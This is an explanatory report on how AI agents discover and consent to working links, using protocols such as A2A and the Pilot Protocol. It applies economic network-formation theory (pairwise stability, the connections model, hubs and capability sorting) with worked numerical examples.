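# Hubs and capability in AI agent networks formed by mutual consent

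## AI agents that choose their partners

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly plans a step, acts through an outside tool or service, and reads the result. In *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms*, Jimenez, Feng and colleagues (2026) include searching for other agents among the steps an agent can take. An agent that lacks the tools for part of a job can look for another agent that has them and hand that part over. When many agents do this, and each can turn the others down, they form a network that nobody designed in advance.

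Economists have studied networks of this kind since the 1990s, with people and firms in mind. They ask whether links gather around the most capable members or members sort into groups of similar capability, a question that also applies to AI agents. Capability here means what an agent is able to do, taken as given. The answer depends on what a link is worth to each side, what resources it takes, and whether one side can create it alone. Whether one side can do so depends partly on how the systems are engineered, which is still unsettled in late 2026.

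How much choice an agent has depends on who controls the pool of candidates. Jimenez and colleagues at the telecoms company Ericsson describe five settings. In the most closed, a company ships an application with its own set of sub-agents. In the second, a corporate network, an administrator controls which agents others can reach. Agents have little choice in either. In the third, an agent knows its partner's domain name and little else, as when a travel service's agent looks for a hotel chain's booking agent, but somebody has already picked the partner. An agent has a real choice when several organizations pool their listings, for instance in a supply-chain consortium, and the most choice when it searches the open internet for any agent suited to the task.

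### How agents find one another

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets AI agents with different owners communicate. Google released it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. That August, the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, announced that it would host the project (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). It reported more than 150 supporting organizations and production uses in supply chains, finance and mobile phones.

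An agent that uses A2A publishes an "agent card", a short machine-readable file at a fixed address on its owner's domain. The card gives the agent's name, description and skills, how to reach it, and the credentials it requires. Another agent fetches the card, and that agent's language model reads the text and decides whether to send the first agent work. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that no human reviews that decision.

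Public cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 cards. The directory *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, which draws on a different sample, lists 421 providers with a card, and only 258 of those cards conform to the current standard. Neither count includes agents that work behind a company's firewall, so they are weak evidence of how many agents use A2A in total. But they suggest that the open market of agents, where any agent could pick any other, is small.

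An agent also can't use a card it doesn't know where to find. Jimenez and colleagues found no standard way to search for agents by what they can do. Several directories offer such a search, each in its own format. For example, the open-source project AGNTCY runs one that sorts skills into 15 broad categories and more than 100 specific ones. The A2A Registry is a website for people to browse and has no interface that programs can query. Southern (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* that a coalition including Google, Microsoft and GitHub published a draft standard for searching for agents in June 2026. The draft, the *ARD Specification*, covers search, federation and checks on publishers.

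Some registries screen agents as well as listing them. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a test on an Alibaba Cloud platform in which the system drops candidates whose registration has expired, whose registry lacks trusted status or whose authentication is too weak. The requesting agent then checks the evidence for the remaining candidates. In such a design, a link needs approval from the registry's operator as well as from both agents, so the operator can rule out a pair that would have agreed.

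All these systems mostly pass along owners' claims about their own agents. A skill on an A2A card consists of a name, a description, some tags and some sample requests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that even public registries of reputation, such as the ERC-8004 standard on the Ethereum blockchain, don't fully solve the problem of who vouches for the accuracy of such claims. The survey adds that a need for reputation can favor incumbents. If agents choose partners by track record, the agents that arrived first may gain the most links and become hubs, even if they aren't the most capable.

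### How an agent accepts or refuses another

Reading an agent's card commits neither agent to working with the other. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, explains that the card is public but the address where the agent accepts work is protected by authentication. The standard makes this protection optional, so an owner can choose not to require it. Authentication establishes who a caller is, but A2A leaves each deployment to decide what that caller may do, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026). That paper, on nuclear licensing, adds a stricter check in which each agent declares which version of the regulatory rules it supports. Two agents with incompatible versions refuse to begin.

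An agent can also refuse a task after contact. A2A gives every task a state, which can be "rejected". Google Cloud's technical reference *Package lf.a2a.v1* says an agent can reject a task at the outset or later, once it has determined that it can't or won't proceed. Another state pauses a task until someone grants authorization. If the client is working for another agent, it can pass the authorization request up the chain to someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the standard explicitly leaves undefined what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it.

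A digital signature on a card shows that nobody has altered the card since its owner signed it. Ghumare stresses that the client, the agent that hands out the work, must still decide separately whether it wants to delegate to the organization that signed.

So both sides have a say in A2A, but only task by task. The standard defines four kinds of object (the card, the task, the message and the finished product), and none of them records a lasting relation between two agents. Owners have to build any lasting relations from credentials, lists of approved partners and contracts. The foundation's announcement gives one example at scale. Huawei's phone assistant and Tencent's WeChat use A2A to let users start messages and calls through the assistant, and the exchange requires "dual authorization".

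The Pilot Protocol, an experimental network layer that sits beneath standards like A2A, records lasting relations between agents. Its specification (Teodor, 2026, *Pilot Protocol*) defines a "trust pair" as a two-sided relationship based on explicit mutual consent. Pilot Protocol's *Core Concepts* describes how agents form and revoke these pairs. Agents are private by default. An agent that wants a partner sends a handshake request with a justification, a central registry relays it, and the recipient approves or rejects it. If two agents have already sent each other requests, the pair forms without further approval. Either agent can revoke the trust at any time.

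A trust pair comes very close to what economists mean by a link. A link is a standing working relation between two agents; unless stated otherwise, both must agree to it and either can end it. What would make an agent agree? Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Internet of Agentic AI*, give a simple answer in a theoretical proposal for teams that span several owners. A participant joins only if

reward − cost of effort − cost of communication ≥ 0,

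where the cost of communication is a sum with one term for each other member of the team. Each of those terms is a linking cost, meaning what one agent gives up to keep one link. Yang and Zhu's teams form for a single task, and the model assumes that a participant who stays out earns nothing elsewhere. With standing links the second assumption is harder to defend, because an agent that turns down one partner may well have another.

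### Links, hubs and equilibrium

In graph theory terms, an agent's degree is the number of links it has. Suppose A works with B and C, but B and C don't work with each other. Then A has degree 2, and B and C each have degree 1. This network is a star, in which one agent has a link to every other and the others have no links among themselves. If B and C also form a link, all three agents have degree 2 and the network becomes a clique, in which every pair has a link.

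Larger networks often combine the two shapes. For example, A, B and C might form a clique, while D works only with A, E only with B, and F only with C. The clique is then the core, a densely connected group, and D, E and F are the periphery, whose few links lead into the core. A hub is an agent with a far higher degree than most others, and the center of a large star is the extreme case.

Game theorists usually test whether a network has settled by checking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two agents each decide whether to request a link, which forms only if both request it. Each linked agent receives a benefit of 3 and has a linking cost of 1. Mutual requests are a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that withdrew would lose a net gain of 2. Making no requests is also a Nash equilibrium, because a lone request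 creates no link. But two agents that can talk to each other would be unlikely to stay unlinked. Economists therefore tend to use pairwise stability for links that need both sides' consent. A network is pairwise stable if no agent gains by cutting one of its links and no two unlinked agents would both gain by linking.

### Are there hubs, are they capable, and do equals stick together?

The claim that a network "centers on its best agents" can mean any of three things, which are easily confused and need separate measures. A few agents may have a large share of the links (concentration). Those few may also be the most capable, and only then does capability concentrate in hubs. Or agents may link mainly to others of similar capability (stratification).

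For concentration a standard choice is Linton Freeman's degree centralization. Take the highest degree in the network, subtract each agent's degree from it, add up the differences, and divide by (n − 1)(n − 2), where n is the number of agents:

centralization = Σ (highest degree − degree of agent i) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)).

The divisor is the sum for a star network. The center of a star has n − 1 links, and each of the other n − 1 agents has one, which is n − 2 fewer. A star therefore scores 1, and a network where every agent has the same number of links scores 0.

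Correlating the agents' ranking by degree with their ranking by capability shows whether the hubs tend to be the capable agents. This rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when more capable agents tend to have more links.

One can measure stratification by averaging the difference in capability between the two agents on each link. This average means little by itself, so one compares it with the average difference over all possible pairs of agents. A much smaller average across links is a sign that agents tend to link with others of similar capability.

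An example with six agents, with capabilities 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, is enough to show that the measures can give different results. A single score is a simplification, because real agents differ in the kinds of capability they have as well as the level. The average capability gap over all 15 possible pairs is 2.3.

| Network | Centralization | Rank correlation of degree and capability | Average gap across links |
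|---|---|---|---|
| Star around agent 6 | 1 | 0.65 | 3.0 |
| Star around agent 1 | 1 | −0.65 | 3.0 |
| Core of 6, 5 and 4, plus links 6–3, 5–2 and 4–1 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 2.2 |
| Two cliques: 6, 5, 4 and 3, 2, 1 | 0 | undefined | 1.3 |
| Ring 6–1–5–2–4–3–6 | 0 | undefined | 3.0 |

Only the rank correlation distinguishes the two stars from each other, and only the gap distinguishes the cliques from the ring. The correlation is undefined for the cliques and the ring because every agent in them has two partners, so neither network has hubs.

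These measures can be misleading. The core-and-periphery network has a higher rank correlation than the star around agent 6, although its links are much less concentrated. This is because five agents in the star tie for last place in degree, and ties lower the correlation. The core-and-periphery network also mixes links between near-equals in the core with links that each span a gap of 3, so its average gap is close to the benchmark of 2.3 and can be mistaken for indifference to capability.

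Centralization also tends to be low in large, sparse networks. In a network of 1,000 agents with an average degree of 5 and a maximum degree of 50, it is about 0.045, even though the agent with 50 partners is surely a hub. For large networks, it makes sense to look at the full distribution of degrees as well.

The differences matter most when something breaks. If agent 6 fails in the star around it, the other five lose their only partner and the network loses its strongest agent. The star around agent 1 is just as fragile, and while it holds, any work that has to cross the network goes through the weakest agent. In the two cliques, one failure takes a partner from two agents and doesn't affect the other three, but agents 3, 2 and 1 never get help from 6, 5 or 4. In *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, a study of 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, Calin (2026) expects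 the shape of agent networks to determine systemic risk but doesn't test the claim. Agents can also depend on infrastructure that the links don't show. On the Pilot Protocol, private agents receive their handshake requests through the central registry, so an outage there could block new links however evenly the existing ones are spread.

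## Pairwise stability when a link needs both sides

The economists Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, defined pairwise stability for networks in which either agent can end a link but only both together can create one. Let g be a network and uᵢ(g) the payoff that agent i gets from it, net of linking costs. Write g − ij for the same network without the link between i and j, and g + ij for the network with that link added. Then g is pairwise stable if

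1. for every link ij in g, uᵢ(g) ≥ uᵢ(g − ij) and uⱼ(g) ≥ uⱼ(g − ij), and
2. for every missing link ij, if uᵢ(g + ij) > uᵢ(g), then uⱼ(g + ij) < uⱼ(g).

The first condition is that no agent would gain by cutting one of its links. The second is that any new link one agent wants would leave the other worse off, so the other refuses. Jackson and Wolinsky assume that an agent agrees to a new link if it would neither gain nor lose from it.

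Whether a network is pairwise stable depends only on whether any agents would now change it. They may have met in any order and by any procedure.

### Why Nash equilibrium isn't enough

In a Nash equilibrium, two agents can lack a link that would benefit both, and the problem gets worse with more agents. In 1991 the game theorist Roger Myerson proposed a game in which every agent lists the partners it wants, and a link forms when two agents list each other. Gilles explains in *Building social networks under consent* (2019) that having no links is always a Nash equilibrium of this game, because an agent that nobody has listed can't form a link by changing its own list. He also shows that a network is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no agent would gain by dropping any set of its links. So if links never hurt, every network is a Nash equilibrium. Five agents can form 1,024 networks. If each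 extra link strictly benefits both sides, all 1,024 are Nash equilibria, but only the complete network, in which every pair has a link, is pairwise stable.

### The connections model

Jackson and Wolinsky's main example is a model in which agents benefit from their partners, their partners' partners and so on, but pay only for their own links. In its symmetric version, agent i's payoff is

uᵢ(g) = Σ δ^d(i,j) − c × (degree of i),

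where the sum runs over all other agents j, and d(i,j) is the number of links on the shortest path from i to j. The number δ lies between 0 and 1, so a partner is worth δ, a partner's partner δ², and an agent that i can't reach nothing. The linking cost c is the same for everyone. Which networks are stable depends on how c compares with δ and δ².

Suppose c is below δ − δ². Two agents without a link are at least two steps apart, so each gets at most δ² from the other. A link would raise that to δ, so each would gain more than the link's cost c, regardless of the rest of the network. Every missing link therefore forms, and only the complete network is stable.

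If c is between δ − δ² and δ, the star is stable. The hub gets δ from each partner, which is more than c, so it keeps all its links. An outer agent that cut its only link would lose access to everyone. Two outer agents could link to each other, but each would gain only δ − δ², which is less than c. With three agents, the star is the only stable network in this range, but with four, at least one other network is always stable too.

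When c is above δ, a link to an agent with no other links costs more than it brings, so no agent keeps one. Every agent in a stable network therefore has either no links or at least two. The empty network is also stable, since a first link would give each side only δ. The threshold for this is lower when agents can fail. In *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* (2026), the empty network is stable once c reaches p²δ, where p is the probability that an agent keeps working. For δ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the threshold is 0.405 instead of 0.5.

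For five agents and δ = 0.5, the ranges are as follows.

| Linking cost c | Network with the highest total payoff | Pairwise stable networks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Complete | Complete only |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Star | Star, ring and others |
| 0.5 to 0.5625 | Star | Ring and empty |
| 0.5625 to 0.875 | Star | Empty only |
| Above 0.875 | Empty | Empty only |

The ring is stable at higher values of c than the star because every partner in it also connects an agent to others. Each agent has two partners and is two links away from two more agents, worth 1.5 in total. An agent that cuts a link becomes the end of a line and gets 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.9375. It loses 0.5625, so it keeps the link as long as c is lower than that. No other network with links is stable when c is above 0.5, because an agent with three or more links would lose at most 0.375 by dropping one.

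When c is between 0.25 and 0.5, the star and the ring are both stable, even though the star has the highest possible centralization and the ring has the lowest. So the costs and benefits of links don't determine by themselves whether hubs form, and the order in which agents meet may matter. The model also doesn't include capability. All five agents are identical, so any of them could be the hub.

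Pairwise stability does rule out separate linked groups. Suppose i and j have a link, and k and l have one in a group with no path to theirs. Agent i finds its link to j worthwhile. Agent k would find a link to j even more worthwhile, because it would gain everything that i gains and reach i as well. By the same reasoning, j would want the link to k. The two groups would therefore connect, so a stable network has at most one connected group, plus perhaps some agents with no links. This argument assumes that the agents are identical and that access to a partner's partners is free.

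Larger networks can be stable at high link costs without a hub. Jackson and Wolinsky give the example of a tetrahedron of 16 agents, with δ = 0.9 and c = 1. Four agents sit at the corners with three links each, and the other twelve are along the edges with two links each. The total payoff is about 140. A star would give 167 with three fewer links, but its hub would lose 0.1 on every link.

### The hub's veto

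At c = 0.6, the five-agent star has a total payoff of 2.2, higher than that of any other network of five agents. Each outer agent gets 0.5 from the hub and 0.25 from each of the other three, minus 0.6 for its link, which leaves 0.65. The hub gets 0.5 from each partner, minus 0.6 for each link, so it loses 0.1 per link. It therefore cuts all its links, which leaves every agent with a payoff of zero.

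Because each link needs the hub's consent, the hub can refuse a partner that brings it too little, however much the partner would gain. In Jackson and Wolinsky's general version of the model, each benefit is multiplied by wᵢⱼ, the value of agent j to agent i, so a hub i keeps an outer partner j only if δwᵢⱼ is at least c. Making the hub more capable gives other agents more reason to link to it, but gives the hub no more reason to accept them. The hub might keep these links if its partners could pay it, and it couldn't refuse them if partners could create links alone.

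An agent can also end up worse off by using its veto. Jackson (2001), in *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks*, considers four agents and a link cost slightly above δ. The empty network is then the only stable one, although a line A–B–C–D would make all four better off. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, A and D get 0.275 each in the line, and B and C get 0.05 each. B can raise its payoff to 0.15 by cutting its link to A. But that leaves C in the middle of a three-agent line, losing 0.1 on each of its links, so C cuts both and B ends up with 0 instead of its original 0.05.

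### Stable networks and efficient networks

Jackson and Wolinsky call a network strongly efficient if no other network has a higher total payoff. They ask whether some rule for dividing the total could make efficient networks stable. The rule must depend on agents' positions and not on their names, and each connected group must share out exactly what it produces. They prove that with three or more agents, for any such rule there is some pattern of production under which every efficient network is unstable.

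The proof needs only three agents. Suppose a network with one link produces a total value of 1, a network with two links produces 1.1, and a network with all three links produces 1. The efficient network has two links, which form a star.

If there is only one link, its two agents are in identical positions and get 0.5 each. The center of the star must therefore get at least 0.5, or it would cut a link. That leaves at most 0.6 of the star's total of 1.1 for the two outer agents, or 0.3 each. But if they link to each other, all three agents are in identical positions and split a total of 1, so each gets about 0.33. The outer agents therefore form the link, even though it lowers the total.

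Splitting the total equally among all agents, linked or not, would remove the conflict, because an agent would gain only from changes that raise the total. But it breaks the second requirement. As Jackson points out, a group that receives less than it produces could do better by breaking away. A company that owns all the agents can impose an equal split or instruct them to maximize the total. Agents with separate owners would need a contract to get the same result, and the most productive agents would have the least reason to sign it.

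Stability and efficiency do not always conflict. In the connections model, the complete network is both stable and efficient when link costs are low. Jackson also shows that the conflict comes from "loose ends", agents with exactly one link. If some efficient network has none, and production depends only on the network's shape, a rule that meets both requirements can make an efficient network stable. In a star, every agent except the center is a loose end, so networks built around a single hub are exposed to the conflict. The conflict can also lead to too many links, as in Jackson and Wolinsky's model of co-authors, who ignore how much time their new projects take from existing partners.

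### Where pairwise stability falls short

Jackson describes pairwise stability as necessary but not sufficient for a network to last. It is a weak test partly because it considers only one link at a time. Gilles gives an example with three agents who each get 3 in the complete network. The third agent gets 0 if it drops either of its links, but 5 if it drops both. The complete network is pairwise stable, but the third agent will leave it if it can drop both links at once.

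Something similar could happen to AI agents that pay a fixed cost to take part in a network. Suppose an agent has three links worth 2 each and pays 7 for the security audits that all its partners require. If it drops one link, it loses 2 and saves nothing, but if it drops all three, it loses 6 and saves 7.

*Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibria in network formation* (Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç, 2008) shows that this weakness is harmless if, in every pairwise stable network, no set of an agent's links has a negative joint value. This holds, for example, when links partly replace each other, so that losing two of them hurts an agent at least as much as the two separate losses added together. The connections model meets this condition, so its results still hold when agents can drop several links at once.

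Groups of three or more can also gain from links when pairs can't. In a trading example that Gilles discusses, members of a connected group trade two goods and share the cost of their links equally. At a cost of 0.51 per link, two agents who form a link lose 0.005 each, so no pair will form one. Three agents joined by two links gain about 0.014 each. The empty network is therefore pairwise stable, even though three agents would form two links if they could agree on both together.

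Another limitation is that agents don't look ahead. In the four-agent line, B cuts its link to A because it compares only its payoffs just before and just after the cut. If B could predict that C would then cut its own links, it would keep the link to A. Jackson thinks short-sightedness is reasonable in large networks, where reactions are hard to forecast, but less so for a few large players, such as airlines choosing alliances.

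In some cases no network is stable. Jackson describes four agents who trade whenever a path connects them and pay 5/96 per link. The payoffs below are multiplied by 96 to give whole numbers.

| Links in place | Payoffs of agents 1, 2, 3, 4 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3–4 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2 and 3 link, and each gets 8 |
| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 13, 8, 8, 13 | 3 cuts 4 and gets 11 |
| 1–2, 2–3 | 11, 6, 11, 0 | 2 cuts 3 and gets 7 |
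| 1–2 | 7, 7, 0, 0 | 3 and 4 link, and each gets 7 |

The last step leads back to the first network, and none of the four networks is stable. If AI agents behaved like this, each agent's number of links would depend on when someone counted them.

Jackson proves that there are no cycles if payoffs follow a bargaining rule under which both sides of every link gain equally from it. Letting links vary in strength, as when an agent sends a partner more or less of its work, may also help. Fixary, Castera and Laraki (2026), in *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games*, prove that a stable network then exists even when each agent has a limited budget to spread over its links. Their result requires that payoffs change without jumps, and that an agent's payoff never falls and then rises again as one link gets stronger.

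A more common difficulty is that too many networks are stable. Herings, Predtetchinski and Seel (2026), in *The Expected Number of Pairwise Stable Networks*, assign every agent a random payoff for every possible network and calculate the average number of pairwise stable networks, which is 1.25 for three agents, 6 for five and 194 for seven. Seven agents can form about 2.1 million networks, so 194 is still a tiny share. Sparse networks are more likely to be stable, because an agent can cut a link alone but needs the other agent's consent to add one. With three agents, the empty network is stable 46% of the time and the complete network 4% of the time.

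Payoffs in real networks aren't random in this way, so the exact numbers don't carry over. I'd expect the general pattern to, though.

 

Herings and colleagues point to numerical work on the connections model with differing valuations, which also suggests that many networks are stable. Chance can then affect which one forms. *The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Watts, 2002) studies a process in which agents add and cut links over time with some randomness. In some cases, this process selects inefficient networks even though efficient ones are stable.

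### Which test suits software agents

Economists have proposed several stricter tests, which differ in the moves they allow. The closest to pairwise stability is pairwise Nash stability. A network passes if no agent gains by dropping any set of its links and no two unlinked agents would both gain by linking. Sadler and Golub's *Games on Endogenous Networks* (2021) extends this to agents that also choose an action, such as how much effort to put in. Stability then requires that no agent gains by changing its action and dropping links at the same time.

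A stability test for AI agents should at least let an agent drop several links at once, because a program can revoke 50 permissions as easily as one. This takes more computation, since an agent with 20 links has 20 single links to consider dropping but more than a million sets of links. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç note that finding an agent's best response in Myerson's game is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every large case. Checking for pairwise stability is quick, and that check is enough when links partly replace each other.

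Pairwise Nash stability doesn't account for swaps, in which two agents link and drop old partners in the same move. Gilles calls a network bilaterally stable if it also survives swaps. Swaps matter when agents have room for only a few partners. Suppose four agents have capabilities 4, 3, 2 and 1, each can keep only one link, and a link is worth the partner's capability. The pairs 4–1 and 3–2 are pairwise Nash stable, because no agent gains by dropping its link and none has room for a second. But if swaps are possible, agents 4 and 3 leave their partners for each other, and 2 and 1 are left to pair up. The choice of test can therefore determine whether a model predicts that agents sort by capability. Bilateral stability is the better test when agents have limited capacity.

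Strong stability is a stricter test that lets any group of agents rearrange the links among its members and cut links to outsiders. A network passes if no group can benefit one member this way without harming another. Jackson and van den Nouweland show in *Strongly stable networks* that when such networks exist, they are the efficient ones, but often none exist. The test suits agents that share an owner or a coordinator. It fits strangers on the open internet less well, because they would have to agree on a joint plan and trust each other to carry it out.

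Farsighted stability assumes that agents judge a move by the network it eventually leads to. A network is farsightedly stable if no agent or pair can start a chain of changes whose final result is better for those who make each change. *A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation* (2019) gives a three-agent example in which the complete network is Nash stable but not farsightedly stable, and also shows that the reverse can happen. Farsighted stability might fit a handful of agents that know each other's goals well, but in a large open network, an agent would have to predict the reactions of many others whose instructions it can't see.

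All these tests assume that either side can end a link alone, but contracts or technical design can prevent this. In a model of agents that store each other's data, *Stability, Efficiency, and Contentedness of Social Storage Networks* (2016) requires both sides to agree to end a link, as well as to form one. A hub in such a network can refuse new partners but can't drop existing ones without their consent, so a star could persist after its hub no longer wants all its links.

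They also assume that agents can tell which option is better. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) proves that agents built on language models can be divided into stable teams if their errors in judging value are less than half the smallest difference in value between teams. In practice that limit was about 0.04, while the agents' errors were between 0.15 and 0.22. The result concerns teams, not links, but the same difficulty would arise with links. If an agent gains or loses only slightly from a link, a stability test is a poor guide to whether the agent will keep it.

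## Being a desirable partner and wanting more partners

In the connections model, all agents are identical and choose only their links. Real agents also choose an action level, such as how much compute to spend on a partner's request or how much data to collect, and this choice affects their partners. Sadler and Golub's *Games on Endogenous Networks* treats both choices together. An outcome consists of a network and an action level for every agent. It is stable if the action levels are a Nash equilibrium given the network, and the network is pairwise stable given the action levels. The test is slightly stricter than Jackson and Wolinsky's, which makes the predictions cleaner. An outcome also fails if an agent would break even by cutting a link, or if two unlinked agents would both break even by linking.

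### What a link is worth

Sadler and Golub mostly study payoffs of the form

uᵢ(G, s) = vᵢ(s) + Σ g(sᵢ, sⱼ),

where G is the network, s is the list of all action levels, and the sum runs over i's partners j. The letter g, which stood for the network in the previous section, now stands for the value of one link, net of the linking cost. It depends on the agent's own action level and its partner's. The private part vᵢ is whatever the agent gets regardless of its links. It can differ from agent to agent and can depend on everyone's action levels in any way.

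Under this form, a partner's partners add nothing to the value of a link, so the connections model doesn't fit. Agents also can't run short of capacity, because at given action levels the linking cost is the same for the hundredth link as for the first. Sadler and Golub therefore recommend the model for small communities, where an agent could realistically keep links with most of the others. The linking cost can still depend on the agent's own action level, which matters a great deal.

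### Two conditions on the value of a link

Write s for an agent's own action level and r for its partner's. One condition concerns what happens when r changes.

- Positive spillovers: if g(s, r) > 0, then g(s, r′) > 0 for every r′ > r.
- Negative spillovers: if g(s, r) > 0, then g(s, r′) > 0 for every r′ < r.

The other condition concerns what happens when s changes.

- Action–link complements: if g(s, r) > 0, then g(s′, r) > 0 for every s′ > s.
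- Action–link substitutes: if g(s, r) > 0, then g(s′, r) > 0 for every s′ < s.

Each rule must also hold with "≥" in place of ">" on both sides. With positive spillovers, an agent with a higher action level is a more desirable partner. With action–link complements, an agent with a higher action level finds links more worthwhile, and with substitutes it finds them less worthwhile.

Economists call these single-crossing conditions, because the value of a link can cross zero only once as the action level rises, and only in one direction. The conditions restrict only the sign of the value. If a partner raises its action level from 2 to 3 and the value of the link falls from 5 to 1, this is compatible with positive spillovers because the link is still worth having.

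Some situations meet neither spillover condition, and the theory makes no prediction about them. Suppose an agent writes reports for its partners. Very short reports are useless, and very long ones take more effort to read than they're worth, so only an agent that writes a moderate amount is a good partner.

### The four combinations

Sadler and Golub prove that each combination of the two conditions allows only one type of stable network. In a nested network, which they call a nested split graph, a better-connected agent is linked to all of a worse-connected agent's partners, apart from itself. In a network of ordered overlapping cliques, one can rank the agents so that each agent and its partners form an unbroken stretch of the ranking. These stretches can vary in length, but neither end of the stretch moves down as one moves up the ranking.

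| Spillovers | Actions and links | Stable network | Example with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Complements | Nested; agents with more links have higher action levels | Partners combine the data they collect into a joint report, which is worth more the more data each brings |
| Positive | Substitutes | Ordered overlapping cliques; partners have similar action levels | Each agent sets how much compute it spends on every partner's requests, which helps the partner but adds to the cost of each link |
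| Negative | Complements | Ordered overlapping cliques; partners have similar action levels | Each agent sets how many requests it sends to every partner, so it gets more help but creates more work for the partner |
| Negative | Substitutes | Nested; agents with more links have lower action levels | Partners share a connection, and heavy traffic from either one slows it down for both |

Sadler and Golub give three examples involving people. Attending religious services regularly makes it easier to form ties (positive spillovers and complements). Studying helps study partners but takes time away from friendships (positive spillovers and substitutes). When people compete for status, big spenders gain more from having friends but make those friends look worse (negative spillovers and complements).

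To see how the combinations work, suppose four agents have fixed action levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the value of a link follows one of the formulas below. The last two columns use the measures from the start of the report, but with gaps in action level instead of capability. The average gap over all pairs is 1.67.

| Combination | Value of a link to the agent with level s | Links that form | Centralization | Average gap across links |
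|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, complements | s + r − 4.5 | 4–1, 4–2, 4–3, 3–2 | 0.67 | 1.75 |
| Positive, substitutes | r − s + 1.5 | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Negative, complements | s − r + 1.5 | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Negative, substitutes | 5.5 − s − r | 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3 | 0.67 | 1.75 |

The two middle rows show the same network, but different agents refuse links in each. When the action is compute spent on partners, agent 2 would gain 3.5 from a link with agent 4, but agent 4 would lose 0.5, so agent 4 refuses. When the action is sending requests, the payoffs are reversed, so agent 2 refuses. In both cases, the agents that others most want as partners least want more links, so agents end up with partners similar to themselves.

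In the top and bottom rows, the most desirable partners also want the most links, so they get them. But the best-connected agent is the most active one in the top row and the least active in the bottom row.

The conditions don't determine how concentrated the links are. If the linking cost in the top row fell from 4.5 to 2.5, every pair would link. The resulting complete network meets the definitions of both a nested network and ordered overlapping cliques. So a nested network may have no hubs, but any it does have will be the agents at one end of the ranking.

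### Capability and action level are different things

The theorem ranks agents by action level, which doesn't have to match their capability. In one of Sadler and Golub's applications the two are closely related, because the private part of an agent's payoff is bᵢsᵢ − ½sᵢ², where bᵢ is its ability and sᵢ is its action level. An agent with no links therefore does best by setting its action level equal to its ability. But the general theorem allows any private part, including one that leads more capable agents to choose lower action levels.

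Suppose agent X spends 2 units of compute and produces 5 units of useful work with each, while agent Y spends 4 and produces 2 with each. Y has the higher action level, but X delivers more work, 10 units against 8. Which is the better partner depends on what partners care about. *Games on Endogenous Networks* shows that its results still hold if the value of a link depends on a function of each agent's action, and this function can differ between agents. Agents are then ranked by the values of their functions. If partners care about the work they receive, and each agent's own interest in links also depends on its output, X ranks above Y. Capability therefore affects the network only by changing what partners receive or how much an agent wants links.

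The theorem applies directly to capability in one special case, when agents can't choose their action level. Each agent then has a fixed type, and capability can replace the action level in both conditions. Whether two agents link then depends only on their own capabilities. When agents do choose their action levels, a third agent can also affect whether the two link, because a link with it may change how much one of them does.

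Action–link complements are also different from what economists call strategic complements, where more effort by one agent leads another to put in more effort too. Suppose two agents review each other's code. If one starts to review more carefully, the other might do the same, or it might check less of its own code because it expects its partner to catch the errors. Either way, more careful reviews make an agent a better partner, so there are positive spillovers. Sadler and Golub point out that assumptions about how efforts affect each other do not further restrict the shape of stable networks.

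Such assumptions do help show that a stable outcome exists. Sadler and Golub prove existence for the two combinations that lead to nested networks, provided efforts are strategic complements and a worthwhile link stays worthwhile when links are added elsewhere. The combinations that lead to cliques may have no stable outcome, even with only two agents. Their counterexample has positive spillovers and action–link substitutes, and each agent in it is either active or idle.

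| Situation | Payoff to each agent | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinked, both active | 1 | They link, and each gets 1.25 |
| Linked, both active | 1.25 | An agent that goes idle gets 1.75, so both go idle |
| Linked, both idle | −0.25 | They cut the link, and each gets 0 |
| Unlinked, both idle | 0 | Both become active, and each gets 1 |

So the prediction that agents sort into cliques depends on the network settling down at all.

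### Agreeing on who is the better partner

The payoff formula and the single-crossing conditions are sufficient for these results but not necessary. Sadler and Golub show that two weaker requirements, consistency and alignment, are enough.

Consistency means that agents agree on who is the more desirable partner. In any outcome, if one agent wants a link with X but not Y, no other agent wants a link with Y but not X. Agents can still differ in how selective they are. One may want both X and Y, while another wants only X.

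Alignment connects how desirable an agent is with how much it wants links. Suppose B is a more desirable partner than A but less desirable than C. Alignment requires B to want a link with another agent D if both A and C want one, and not to want one if neither does.

When both requirements hold, ranking the agents by how much others want them as partners and by how much they want partners themselves gives either the same order or exact reverses. If the order is the same, every stable network is nested. If it is reversed, every stable network consists of ordered overlapping cliques.

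These requirements cover some cases that the payoff formula doesn't. Suppose agents share what they find out, and each extra piece of information is worth less than the last. The value of a link then depends on how much information an agent already has, not just on two action levels. But a link is still worth having whenever the partner contributes more than the linking cost, so everyone prefers partners that contribute more, and consistency holds. Alignment also holds if the linking cost depends on an agent's own contribution in the same way for everyone, and either always rises or always falls with it.

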